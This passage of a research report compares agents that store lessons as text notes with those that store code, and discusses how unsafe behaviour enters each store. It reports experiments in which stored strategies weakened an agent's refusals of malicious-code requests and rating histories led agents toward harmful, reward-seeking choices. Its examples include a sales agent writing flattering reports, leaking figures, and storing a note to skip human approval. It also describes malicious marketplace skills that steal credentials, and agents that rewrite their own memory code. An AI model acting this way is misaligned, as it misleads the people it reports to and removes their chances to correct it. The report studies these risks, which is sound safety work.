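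Code also benefits when tasks repeat. WebArena creates many of its tasks by filling in the same templates, and ASI keeps separate functions for each website, so a function has a good chance of fitting a later task. But AppWorld also contains variants of the same scenario, so a lack of repetition can't fully explain why code did so badly on the 90 tasks, and the functions must also have been too narrow or wrong.

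The strength of the model is a less convincing explanation. A weak model may write poor functions, as GPT-3.5 did in the tool-maker experiment, or stop after calling one, as GPT-OSS-120B did. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the functions that failed in *Metis*, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the ones that succeeded in ASI. Feng and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's success without memory and the gap between text and code (correlation 0.23, p = 0.47). This is weak evidence because they tested only 11 models, and only Gemini was strong on AppWorld. Without memory, it solved 68.3% of the AppWorld subtasks, while the next best model solved 27.3%. The study therefore does not show whether other strong models would also do better with small functions.

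The quality of the notes matters too, because better notes leave less for code to add. The text-based agent that ASI beat stored only routines from attempts judged successful. Feng and colleagues' notes also contained warnings about the environment, and the text in *Metis* includes facts and common mistakes. The four studies compared tested notes with tested functions only on the single shopping website, where the functions scored 1.1 points higher.

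## How errors and unsafe behaviour enter each store, and what checks catch them

The experiments that compare text with code mostly count completed tasks. But an agent can complete a task and store something from it that later does harm. Suppose the sales agent writes `send_report(address)`, a function that emails the weekly report, and uses it successfully to send the report to the manager. Later, a customer asks how sales are going, and the agent calls the function with the customer's address. The function runs without error and leaks the company's internal figures to the customer.

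### How a fault spreads

A faulty function repeats its error on every call, while the model can ignore a faulty note. However, a note can influence any decision the model makes while the note is in its context, including decisions in tasks very different from the one that produced it.

Suppose the manager praises a report in which sales rose, and the agent stores the note "the manager likes reports that show growth". In the next report, the agent may compare the week with an unusually poor one, leave bad news out of a forecast, or pick a flattering scale for a chart. The note is true, so a fact check would not catch the problem.

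Either a bad note or a faulty function can do more damage, depending on how widely the agent uses it. If the harness retrieves a bad note for 50 tasks and the model acts on it in 40% of them, the note affects 20 tasks. A function that always returns a wrong result affects 15 tasks if the agent calls it in 15, but 45 if three other functions also call it and the agent uses each of those in ten more tasks. The agent can correct all future calls by fixing that one function. A bad note may have led the agent to write further notes, which it would have to find separately.

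### Notes that weaken refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested for "misevolution", in which agents become less safe as they learn from their own work. Some experiments retrained the model or rearranged the steps of its work, but others changed only the stored text or tools.

One text experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent, running Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on real software repairs for three rounds and summarized its attempts as strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious programs, with the strategies in its context. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests and fulfilled 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 20.6%. For the remaining 25%, it apparently neither refused nor produced a working program.

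The strategies came from ordinary repairs, so nobody had given the agent harmful examples. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience uncritically. However, the experiment compared the strategies only with an empty memory, so any long passage of coding advice might have had some of the same effect. It also tested only one model.

A short instruction in the prompt to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the model's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and reduced the share of requests it fulfilled from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent was still far less safe than it had been with no memory.

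Another experiment examined what agents learn from ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of its past actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had gone well before but now harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, an agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, no model made an unsafe choice in any case.

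The researchers designed these histories to invite the mistake, so the rate does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. They also had a simulated customer service agent build its own history over 100 interactions, testing it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until some point between the 50th and 60th interactions, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. The agent's record of the high rating was accurate, so the harm came from what the model inferred from it, as with the note about growth.

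### Tools with hidden vulnerabilities

To test stored code, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second was similar but could contain a security risk, such as an archive with a file path that leads outside the folder. A model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task unsafely and, if so, whether the tool was vulnerable or the agent had used a sound tool carelessly.

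Averaged over eight models, the agents were unsafe in 65.5% of cases. The tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases, and the agent misused a sound tool in 31.0%. The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as "over 76%", but its table lists 76% for the worst model, GPT-4o. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unsafe in 56% of cases. Each model was tested on only 25 cases, so one case changes its rate by four points.

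In nearly half of the unsafe cases, a perfect test of the tool would have found nothing wrong. A tool can be adequate for one task and unsafe for another. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify the patients.

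The experiment shows that agents keep vulnerable tools and use them again. It does not show that storing tools makes an agent less safe on a given task, because models also write vulnerable code when they have no memory, and the main results do not include a rate for agents that write new code for the second task.

The last experiment tested whether agents would refuse malicious code from outside. The researchers inserted such code into copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious of the six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the samples, and two models refused only one sample in 371. When the prompt told the agent to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.5%, so both still missed nearly a third. An agent that looks for danger may also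 reject harmless projects, which these figures do not count.

### Why these rates do not rank text against code

| What the agent had | What the test contained | Unsafe outcomes | Same test without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from software repairs | Requests for malicious programs | 20.6% | 0.6% |
| Histories with ratings | 40 cases that invite a harmful choice | Over 60% for leading models | 0% |
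| Tools from earlier tasks | 25 tasks with possible security risks | 65.5% on average | Not in the main results |
| Projects with malicious code | 371 projects to turn into tools | 92.7% to 99.7% | Does not apply |

The last row does not show that code is the most dangerous thing to store, because the models differed between experiments and the researchers chose cases likely to expose one particular weakness in each. The requests for malicious programs test whether the agent helps someone who wants to do harm, the security tasks test whether it is careful in ordinary work, and the malicious projects test whether it can spot an attack in someone else's code.

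A fair comparison would give one model the same past tasks in two runs, storing the lessons as text in one and as functions in the other. Both agents, and a third without memory, would then face the same harmful requests and security risks. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have quite different rates.

### Scans of published skills

Agents can also install skills that strangers have published. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace. The skills stole browser credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys.

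Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, measured how common risky skills are. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, and 31,132 remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills and skills not written in English.

The scanner looks for 14 patterns, such as hidden instructions and code that sends data to an outside address. It searches the instructions and scripts for known signs of these patterns, and a set of language tools looks for manipulative or disguised text. If either check flags something, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the whole skill and gives a verdict.

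The scanner flagged 26.1% of the skills. Of all the skills, 12.8% showed only poor practice, such as not specifying which version of an outside package to install. Another 8.1% showed patterns that could be careless or malicious, and 5.2% showed patterns that strongly suggest malice or create an immediate risk. The researchers examined the 87 most suspicious skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

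| Type of skill | Number of skills | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With scripts | 3,574 | 40.6 |
| Instructions only | 27,558 | 24.2 |

The probability of being flagged as vulnerable is about 1.7 times as high for skills with scripts as for those without. Liu and colleagues write that skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of flagged skills per unflagged skill in each group.

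Even that ratio may overstate the danger of scripts. The scanner flagged long skills more often than short ones, and scripts tend to make a skill longer. Dangerous commands in code are also easier to recognize than harmful advice in prose. The paper's counts add some uncertainty, because it gives 3,574 both as the number of skills with scripts and as the number of scripts left after removing copies. If skills were counted as instruction-only because their scripts were copies, the instruction-only group contains some code.

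Most of the flagged skills (about 6,700, or 82%, estimated from the rates in the table) had no scripts, because instruction-only skills are much more common. The scanner found attempts to manipulate the model in only 209 skills, so nearly all the flags on instruction-only skills were for something else, such as instructions to run risky commands.

Leaving scripts out of a skill can also move the risk to a later stage. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, points out that if a skill contains only documentation, its results are only as reliable as the code the agent writes from it. A scan before installation cannot examine code the agent has not yet written.

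The scan covered two marketplaces about two months after the format appeared. About 17% of the skills in the first collection had already disappeared from their repositories, and malicious ones may have been more likely to disappear. The rates may have changed considerably since.

### What each check misses

Designers can check an item before the agent saves it, limit what the item can do, or make it easier to remove. Most checks on code have some counterpart for notes.

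| Check | For a function | For a note |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Run it on inputs with known answers | Have an agent follow it on test tasks |
| Static analysis | Search the code for dangerous patterns | Search the text for suspicious wording |
| Sandboxing | Run it in an isolated environment | Isolate the actions the agent takes after reading it |
| Permissions | Limit the data and services it can use | Limit who can write it and which tasks can retrieve it |
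| A second agent | Repeat the result by calling the function | Repeat the result by following the note |
| Human review | Read the code | Read the text |
| Versioning and rollback | Restore an earlier version | Restore an earlier version |

Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. A test of `weekly_total` on an ordinary week would not show whether it handles refunds correctly. Agent Skill Induction rejected most new functions, but it tested each one only on the task it came from. The test can also be wrong. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li and colleagues describe a robotics study in which about a quarter of the failed attempts analysed involved success criteria that the instructions omitted or contradicted. In another study, the best of 13 models at judging robot tasks scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

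In *OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes control programs for a robot dog, such as one for turning around. Before a program enters the skill library, a code review examines its interface, parameters and safety assumptions, and a simulation tests whether it runs reliably. Its code then stays fixed, and the model can only choose which skill to use and set values such as speed and distance within fixed limits. The limits matter because a program that is safe at one speed may be unsafe at another. However, a simulation cannot include every surface the robot will walk on, and the experiments measured how quickly the robot responds, not how many faulty programs the checks stop.

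Static analysis can find dangerous code without running it, but it cannot check whether the code gives the right answer. The division by 100 in `weekly_total` looks the same whether the database uses cents or dollars. Liu and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 skills that two security researchers had labeled by hand. It found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged eight others. Some of the skills it missed assembled a web address from pieces, activated only under certain conditions, or described a harmful action in innocent language. An attacker can use the last method in notes too, because it requires no code. Having a model read the flagged skills reduced false alarms, but it also lowered the share of vulnerable skills found from 91.2% with the pattern search alone to 82.5%.

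A sandbox limits the damage code can do outside its environment, but it cannot prevent misuse of the access a function needs. For example, `weekly_total` must be able to read the sales database, and it can still return a wrong total from inside the sandbox. A note does not run, but an agent that follows it can act within the same sandbox.

Permissions can be more precise. According to *TRUSS* (2026), a skill's actual power depends on the permissions of the agent that uses it, so a script for adding up sales may be able to read private files if the agent can. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, state a stricter rule:

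*T*ₛ ⊆ *T*ₚ

The agent may use a skill only if the current task permits every tool that the skill declares. This rule would stop a skill for adding up sales from sending email. But it would not stop `send_report` from emailing a customer, because the skill needs the same tool to send the report to the manager. The company would also have to limit the addresses.

In practice, permissions are often looser. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) criticizes the usual arrangement, in which a user approves a skill once, at installation, and the agent trusts it from then on. A skill can also direct the agent to run a script that downloads more code, so the code that runs later may differ from what the user approved. Skills therefore need checks while they run as well as inspection before installation.

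A second agent can repeat a result without relying on the first agent's memory of it. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents that program robots. In one task, a simulated robot found a radio on a table but could not reach it, because the motion-planning software kept rejecting the destination as too close to the table. The agent wrote a routine that tries other directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio. The agent then proposed a general skill for similar failures.

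Before the skill enters the library, a second agent receives the proposal and attempts the original task from several starting conditions. It marks each part of the proposal as sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent accepts only entries that led the second agent to succeed.

This check works for notes because ASPIRE's skills are mainly notes. Each one describes a type of failure, when the advice applies and how to fix the problem, sometimes with a sketch of the code. The check also tests whether a note makes sense to an agent that wasn't there when the problem was first solved. In a small test, advice from simulation helped an agent program a real robot of a different design. The robot handled a drawer successfully in 11 of 20 trials with the advice and in none without it. The robot lifted a can in 19 trials with the advice and 13 without it.

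The second agent judges only whether the task succeeds, so it could approve a method that works but has harmful side effects. If both agents use the same model, they may make the same mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the check happens only once, so an entry can later become outdated or mislead an agent on a different task.

Human reviewers can judge whether an agent should be doing something in the first place. The manager knows that customers should not see internal sales figures, even if nobody has written this down. But careful review takes time. The two researchers who labeled skills for Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each one and initially disagreed about 34 of the 200. At that pace, one person would need about 7,800 to 15,600 hours to review all 31,132 skills. Notes are usually quicker to read, but their effects are harder to predict, so a manager might well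 approve the note about reports that show growth.

Versioning and rollback limit how long a fault lasts, but do not detect it. They work at least as well for text as for code. Comparing several kinds of memory, Han and colleagues rate text and databases outside the model as the easiest to audit, because the harness can record where an entry came from and when someone deleted it. However, restoring the old `send_report` does not recall emails already sent, and restoring `weekly_total` does not correct the notes the agent wrote from wrong totals. A programmer can search the code for every function that calls `weekly_total`, but can trace the decisions a note influenced only if the harness recorded which notes were in the context each time.

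### Whether code is easier to check

Badhe and colleagues say that before an agent uses them, tools can be verified by their specified inputs and outputs, skills can be partly verified, and records of past events cannot be verified. This fits the common view that code is easier to check than text. Running a function once on a given input usually shows what it does with that input, as long as the data and the environment stay the same.

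A written procedure takes more runs to test than code because the model may carry it out differently each time. If one version of a procedure succeeds 90% of the time and another 95%, a tester would need to run each version more than 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The tester would also have to repeat the test for a new model, which might follow the same procedure differently.

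The advantage is smaller for other kinds of notes. The agent can check the note "amounts are in cents" by comparing one order with the price list, which is easier than testing a function with many branches. A function's test results can also go out of date, as they would after the switch to dollars.

A function that passes its tests can still be unsafe in a different context. `send_report` could pass every test that uses the manager's address and still leak the figures to a customer. In the experiment with paired tasks, almost half of the unsafe results involved tools that had nothing wrong with them. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before the agent stores it and having a model judge its safety again whenever the agent uses it in a new context, but they did not test this. For `send_report`, the second check would have to look at the recipient, because the code is the same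 for the manager and the customer.

Tests cannot show that a function's purpose is acceptable. Suppose an agent turns its note about growth into `comparison_week()`, which always picks the week with the lowest sales in the past year. A test could confirm that the function does this, but the reports would still mislead readers. A reviewer can see the rule by reading the function. The note leaves the choice of week to the model each time, so a reviewer would have to find the pattern of flattering choices in the reports.

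## Whether adding code is closer to self-modification than adding notes

The note about growth and the function `comparison_week()` can both lead the sales agent to write misleading reports. Many people would still find the function more alarming, because writing it looks more like changing the agent itself. How much this difference matters depends on what counts as self-modification, a term researchers use for several things.

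### Narrow and wide meanings

On the narrowest view, only a change to the model's weights counts as self-modification, so neither notes nor code skills qualify. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that self-improving systems have mostly rewritten what surrounds the model, such as prompts or code, and presents an agent that edits its own weights instead.

In an older sense, self-modification is something programs do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-modifying code as programs that alter their own instructions while they run. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its code whenever it could prove that the change raised its expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a single step, in which a program takes its own source code as input and outputs the source code of its successor. Saving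 `weekly_total` doesn't meet this definition, because the agent writes the function without processing the rest of its program. In looser usage, an agent modifies itself when it edits any of its own software, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) applies the term to changes in a coding agent's runtime components.

In its broadest sense, self-modification covers any change that shapes what the agent does later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines it as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its learning and decision-making. These components include memory, the learning method, the rule for accepting changes, the hypotheses the agent can represent, and the source of its rewards. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the prompts, tools and control logic around a fixed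 model as a single "textual or code state", so editing a prompt is the same kind of modification as editing a tool.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two standards for self-improvement. Its formal definition covers updates that an agent brings about in its model or in the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it, so a useful note would count. Its history of the field is stricter and requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own logic, heuristics or learning algorithm. It therefore excludes Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which improved with experience but had a fixed learning algorithm. A sales agent that collects notes or functions under fixed rules for writing and retrieving them is in much the same position as the checkers program.

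Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts such cases by what changes. Koch does not count a change in a system's state as self-modification if its rules stay the same. The levels beyond that, in ascending order, are changing a low-level rule, changing a mechanism that controls other rules, and changing the criterion by which the system judges changes. Koch defines a rule as any fairly stable structure that constrains a class of operations, so it need not be code. The log of the sales agent's first Monday is closer to a state, while "divide sales amounts by 100" works as a rule whether the agent stores it as a sentence or as a line of Python.

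A note can even affect the criterion for success. If the model that decides which attempts succeeded also reads the note "the manager likes reports that show growth", it may start to save lessons from flattering reports and discard lessons from honest ones.

Koch also requires the change to come from within the system, so the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. In the *Metis* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote functions for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore did not modify itself, but the larger system of both models and their harness did.

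Few of these definitions count adding a code skill as self-modification but not adding a note. A definition does so only if it treats the skill library, but not the notes, as part of the agent's program, which is how Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's memory.

### The case that code is closer

Sumers and colleagues call writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because new procedures can easily introduce bugs or allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions. In their sketch of a shopping assistant, the agent may record its dealings with customers and read its own code, but it may not change that code.

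This judgement about design isn't based on an experiment. It also isn't an exact comparison of text and code, because the procedural memory it refers to isn't limited to programs. But some features of code skills support it.

A code skill adds to the actions an agent can take. Often it only saves steps, but an agent that installs outside software, as Alita does, may become able to do things it had no practical way to do before.

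Code also runs without further interpretation. Suppose the sales agent learns to leave refunds out of its totals. If it stores the lesson as a note, the model reads the note every Monday and may override it in the week of a product recall, when leaving out refunds would badly mislead the manager. If the lesson is a line in `weekly_total`, the function still leaves out refunds that week, so a choice the agent made months ago replaces one it would otherwise make now. The model may not have that line in its context.

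Code skills can call other skills, so a single call can run several layers of the agent's past decisions. Notes can refer to other notes, but each one has an effect only after the model reads it, and the model can decide at any point not to follow them.

These are good reasons to think that a function changes an agent more firmly than a note recording the same lesson. They do not settle how a function compares with a note about something else.

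### Which part of the agent changes

Sumers and colleagues divide updates to an agent's code by the part each update affects. The table applies their categories to the sales agent and adds the examples they knew of in 2023.

| Part of the agent | Example for the sales agent | Existing systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A line in the prompt template: "state every total in dollars" | APE, which works out instructions from sample inputs and outputs |
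| Actions on the outside world | The function `weekly_total` | Voyager |
| Retrieval | A rule that fetches the newer of two conflicting notes | None they knew of |
| Learning and decision-making | A rule that saves a lesson only after a complaint | None they knew of |

They single out changes to learning and decision-making as risky, both for how well the agent works and for its alignment (whether it still pursues the aims its designers intended). They do not rank all four parts by risk.

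The list includes text as well as code, since a prompt template is text. An agent could also change how it learns without changing any code, by rewriting the model's prompt for choosing which lessons to save.

Voyager writes a great deal of code, but that code changes only how it acts in Minecraft. Its designers fixed how it chooses tasks, judges success and retrieves functions, so it learns to make a diamond pickaxe by the same process it used for its first wooden one, no matter how many functions it has stored. The worry about subverting designers' intentions applies much more to an agent that could rewrite its own success check to approve everything.

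Researchers have since built agents that change the other parts. Some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their whole program, while others rewrite only the code that manages their memory.

### Agents that rewrite their memory code

*MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long records, such as months of conversation. Its memory has four layers: the full record, summaries of it, dated facts about how people and things are related, and executable skills. Each layer has five short methods that determine which items to admit, which to keep in the active index, what to pass up to the next layer, how to rank items for a question, and whether to stop searching or continue in a more detailed layer.

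The agent improves its memory by changing these methods. The system traces each wrong answer to the first method that lost the necessary evidence. The model then rewrites that method, or the system switches a whole layer on or off. Wang and Liu call this step "self-modification". The label fits better here than it would for *Metis*, because here the same model answers the questions and rewrites the methods.

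Some requirements remain outside the agent's control. The full record must stay unchanged, and every summary, fact or skill must cite the parts of the record it came from. A new version must also be tested against the old one on the same questions. To pass, it must use fewer tokens or be more accurate by a statistically significant margin, without doing worse on the other measure. In Koch's terms, the agent changes a mechanism but not the criterion for judging changes.

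With Qwen3.5-27B, these edits raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.8% to 60.8% and reduced the text the model read from about 2,400 to 2,000 tokens per question. On a test about long conversations, the most useful edit stopped an outdated summary from ending the search too early.

Without the acceptance test, average accuracy reached only 58.1%. The agent's edits looked even better on the questions used to choose them, but only 10% to 24% of the improvement carried over to other questions, compared with 53% to 78% with the test. An agent that judged its memory edits by their apparent success would often have kept changes that did little good.

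*MemScope* (Su, Guo et al., 2026) divides the work between two agents. The first performs tasks with a fixed model. The second, called the "Patch Agent", is used when the first agent's accuracy on a batch of tasks falls more than five percentage points below its earlier best on the same tasks. The Patch Agent reads the records of the first agent's attempts, its stored memories and the code that saves and retrieves them. It can then replace specific lines of that code, or change nothing if it decides that the memory was not at fault. This is self-modification only if the two agents are counted as one system.

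The edits are small, with the median of 14 changes altering 4.4% of the memory code. In one run, the Patch Agent raised the threshold for retrieving a memory from 0.7 to 0.8 to keep out irrelevant ones. That excluded too much, so it later settled on 0.75.

Small edits can still have large effects, because the code runs whenever the agent uses its memory. On 67 ALFWorld household tasks not used in the editing, the agent succeeded 34 times with the original memory code and 48 times with the edited code. On 70 web research questions, the edited version got eight right that the original missed, and missed two that the original got right. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the two versions also built up different memories as they worked.

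If the sales agent could edit its memory code, it could make the harness show the newer of two conflicting notes. That would resolve the conflict over whether amounts are in cents or dollars, and every later conflict of the same kind. But the agent could also set the retrieval threshold so high that the note "amounts are in dollars" never reached the model. A missing note is much harder for the model to detect than an error in a note it can read.

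### Text that works as a program

Memory code seems to be a strong reason to worry about adding code. However, an argument from the theory of computation suggests that text can do anything code can, so adding notes may be just as close to self-modification.

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine, so it can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can.

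Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, simulated such a machine with a language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. The universal machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. The model's memory was a set of named pieces of text. Some held the symbols on the tape, and 15 held prompts, one for each state. The prompt for state A, for example, expresses the rule that if the current symbol is 0, the machine leaves it, moves right and goes to state B, whereas if the symbol is 1, the machine leaves it, moves right and stays in state A. Each step of the simulation works like this:

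1. Ordinary software takes the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
3. The software finds these three items in the reply and saves them in memory.
4. The cycle repeats until the name of the next prompt is "halt".

Every step of a computation on this machine is one of 29 cases, because its 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations, and one state does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 cases, and it replied correctly each time. The simulation is therefore correct for any number of steps, as long as the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and the memory can grow without limit. Schuurmans met the first condition by switching off the randomness in the model's choice of words, but any real memory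 is finite.

The software that connects the model to its memory performs some of the computation, although Schuurmans restricted it to simple operations such as matching patterns. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) concede that this weakens the result, and they remove both the separate memory and the pattern matching. Their version uses a long string as the memory. The model reads a short stretch at the start of the string and adds its output to the end, and the stretch then moves forward by one symbol. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. However, language models do not usually generate text this way, because in this method each new symbol goes to the end of the string even when the model has read only the beginning.

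Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a more general result about prompts. They constructed one Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. Leaving out the steps that encode the input and decode the answer, the theorem says that for every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ such that, for every input *x*,

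generate(π_φ · *x*) = φ(*x*)

The dot means that the input follows the prompt. The Transformer is the same for every function, and the prompt is the same for every input. The Transformer can't have memorized the answers, because there are infinitely many functions and the Transformer has a fixed size.

The prompt contains a program in a simple language. Each instruction moves left or right on one of two tapes, writes 0 or 1, jumps to another instruction if the current symbol has a given value, or halts. For example, a three-instruction program can ensure that a cell contains a 1. The first instruction jumps to the third if the cell already contains a 1, the second writes a 1, and the third halts. The Transformer carries out the program one instruction at a time, writing out each step to keep track of its progress. A computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine takes at most on the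 order of *t* log *t* written steps.

Qiu and colleagues constructed the Transformer mathematically rather than training it. They assume that its arithmetic is exact and that it can reason for as long as the computation requires. They also simplify attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier text, so that each attention step uses only the highest-scoring earlier positions, whereas real models spread their attention more widely.

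In both constructions, the model stays fixed and the text determines what it computes. So an agent allowed to write only notes could in principle store any procedure it could write in Python. Schuurmans's machine also complicates Koch's distinction between a system's state and its rules. The 15 prompts never change, so new symbols on the tape change only the machine's state. But the tape can describe another machine, and the same symbols are then that machine's rules.

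Neither result means that a deployed agent will follow its notes the way a computer follows a program. Schuurmans found the model's behaviour brittle. Some models he tried failed, and he could not get reliable replies to prompts that used "else" as well as "if". Deployed agents also work from ordinary sentences, and their replies usually involve some randomness. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is

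0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and even simple programs can take far more steps than that on such a small machine. The theorem about prompts is further from practice, because it concerns a specially constructed network and not one that learned from human writing.

The argument is also too broad if it is the only reason to call notes self-modification. A user's question affects what the model computes too, but nobody would say that an agent modifies itself by receiving one. A note differs from a question in that the agent wrote it and it stays in memory for later tasks, which is equally true of a function.

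### A note that reaches further than a function

A more practical objection to a sharp line is that notes can be about the agent's own rules. Suppose the sales agent's instructions require the manager's approval before it emails anyone outside the company. The manager, in a hurry, tells it to send a supplier some figures without waiting. The agent then stores the note "skip approval when the user is in a hurry".

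The manager gave permission for one email, but the note turns this into a rule for all users and all kinds of approval. If the agent handles 40 requests a week that need approval, and ten come from people who seem to be in a hurry, the note could change ten decisions a week, while `weekly_report` runs only once, on Monday. The note also lets anyone avoid the check by writing "urgent" in the request.

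The model may decline to follow the note, for example because the email contains customers' bank details. But agents are not always this cautious about their memories. One coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once its context included its own notes from ordinary repairs. Even if the model follows the note in 40% of the cases where it applies, it still skips four approvals a week.

The note's effect also depends on the harness. If the harness holds every outgoing email until the manager clicks a button, the note makes no difference to those emails, because the model can't skip that step. A note can change only the decisions that the designers left to the model, though in many agents that is most decisions.

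The agent could also have stored the same lesson as code, such as a function that sends an email at once if the request contains the word "urgent". The function would skip the check every time the word appeared, even for an email with bank details. It would also miss a user who wrote "my train leaves in five minutes", though a model would easily recognize that this user was in a hurry. The code is therefore harder for the agent to override, but the note covers more situations.

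### Five stored items compared

The next table compares the approval note with four other things an agent might store. The note counts as a standing instruction here because the harness is assumed to show it in every task.

| Stored item | What changes | Decisions it reaches | Can the model decline it? | Does it alter later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "amounts are in cents" | The notes | Those that involve sales amounts | Yes | Only through lessons that rely on it |
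| Written procedure of ten steps | The notes | The steps of each Monday report | Yes, at every step | Only through lessons that rely on it |
| Report function: `weekly_report` | The action set | Each Monday report, and any function that calls it | Only before calling it | Slightly, by leaving less detail in the record |
| Standing instruction: "skip approval when the user is in a hurry" | The instructions for every task | Every request that needs approval | Yes, but it may not | Yes, by removing occasions for correction |
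| Code that changes what memory saves or retrieves | The harness | Every task that uses memory | No | Yes, directly |

Whether an item is a standing instruction depends on the harness as well as its wording. Every entry in ACE's playbook is a standing instruction, whereas ReasoningBank would show the approval note only when a similar request came up.

Both the code and the note can reduce what the agent learns later. When the agent uses `weekly_report`, the record of the task shows one call instead of ten actions, so a model that reviews the record has less to learn from. The approval note has a more serious effect, because each request for approval gives the manager a chance to catch a mistake. The agent learned about cents only because the manager complained. If it asks less often, it will receive fewer corrections, including ones that might have led it to delete the note.

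The model can't bypass a change to its memory code, because that code selects what the model reads before the model produces any output. The change also affects notes and functions that the agent writes later. Of the five items, it is the closest to self-modification under almost any definition that leaves out the weights. This is because of the part of the agent it changes, not because it is code, since `weekly_total` is also code and doesn't have that effect.

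The `weekly_report` function is closer to self-modification than the written procedure with the same ten steps, because the code carries out the individual steps instead of the model. The approval note changes the agent more than either of them, even though it is text that the model can ignore, because it applies to many kinds of request and weakens a check that people placed on the agent.

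## Whether rules on self-improving AI should treat code and notes differently

People who propose limits on self-improving AI worry mainly about systems that could build more capable successors. A sales agent that saves the function `weekly_total` is far from doing that, but some proposals are worded broadly enough to cover the function, the written procedure and even the note about cents.

### What the proposals would restrict

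The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and other countries. The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system to "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. It covers exact copies and new AI systems that are at least as capable. The statement does not define "improve" or mention prompts or stored memory. It also calls for methods to make the red lines testable, so the red line is not yet a finished rule.

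Later that year, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used a wider word, "adaptation". *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* quotes them as including "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval among the possible sources of severe risk. The phrase seems aimed at systems that spread and survive on their own, though an agent that saves a note has also adapted in some sense. The ministers described this as a risk and did not ban it.

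*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes the condition "No AIs improving other AIs". The plan allows minor help, such as an assistant that corrects a programmer's typos. In an online discussion, a defender of the plan said that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimization, and not to code that humans write. Another reader objected that this still includes nearly every useful AI system, such as ChatGPT. The distinction also leaves out programs like `weekly_total`, which a language model wrote, so it is neither human-written code nor a direct product of optimization.

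The first article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid countries from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence "by any means". That would include building it by accumulating memory, if this were possible. The article does not cover an agent that only gets better at sales reports.

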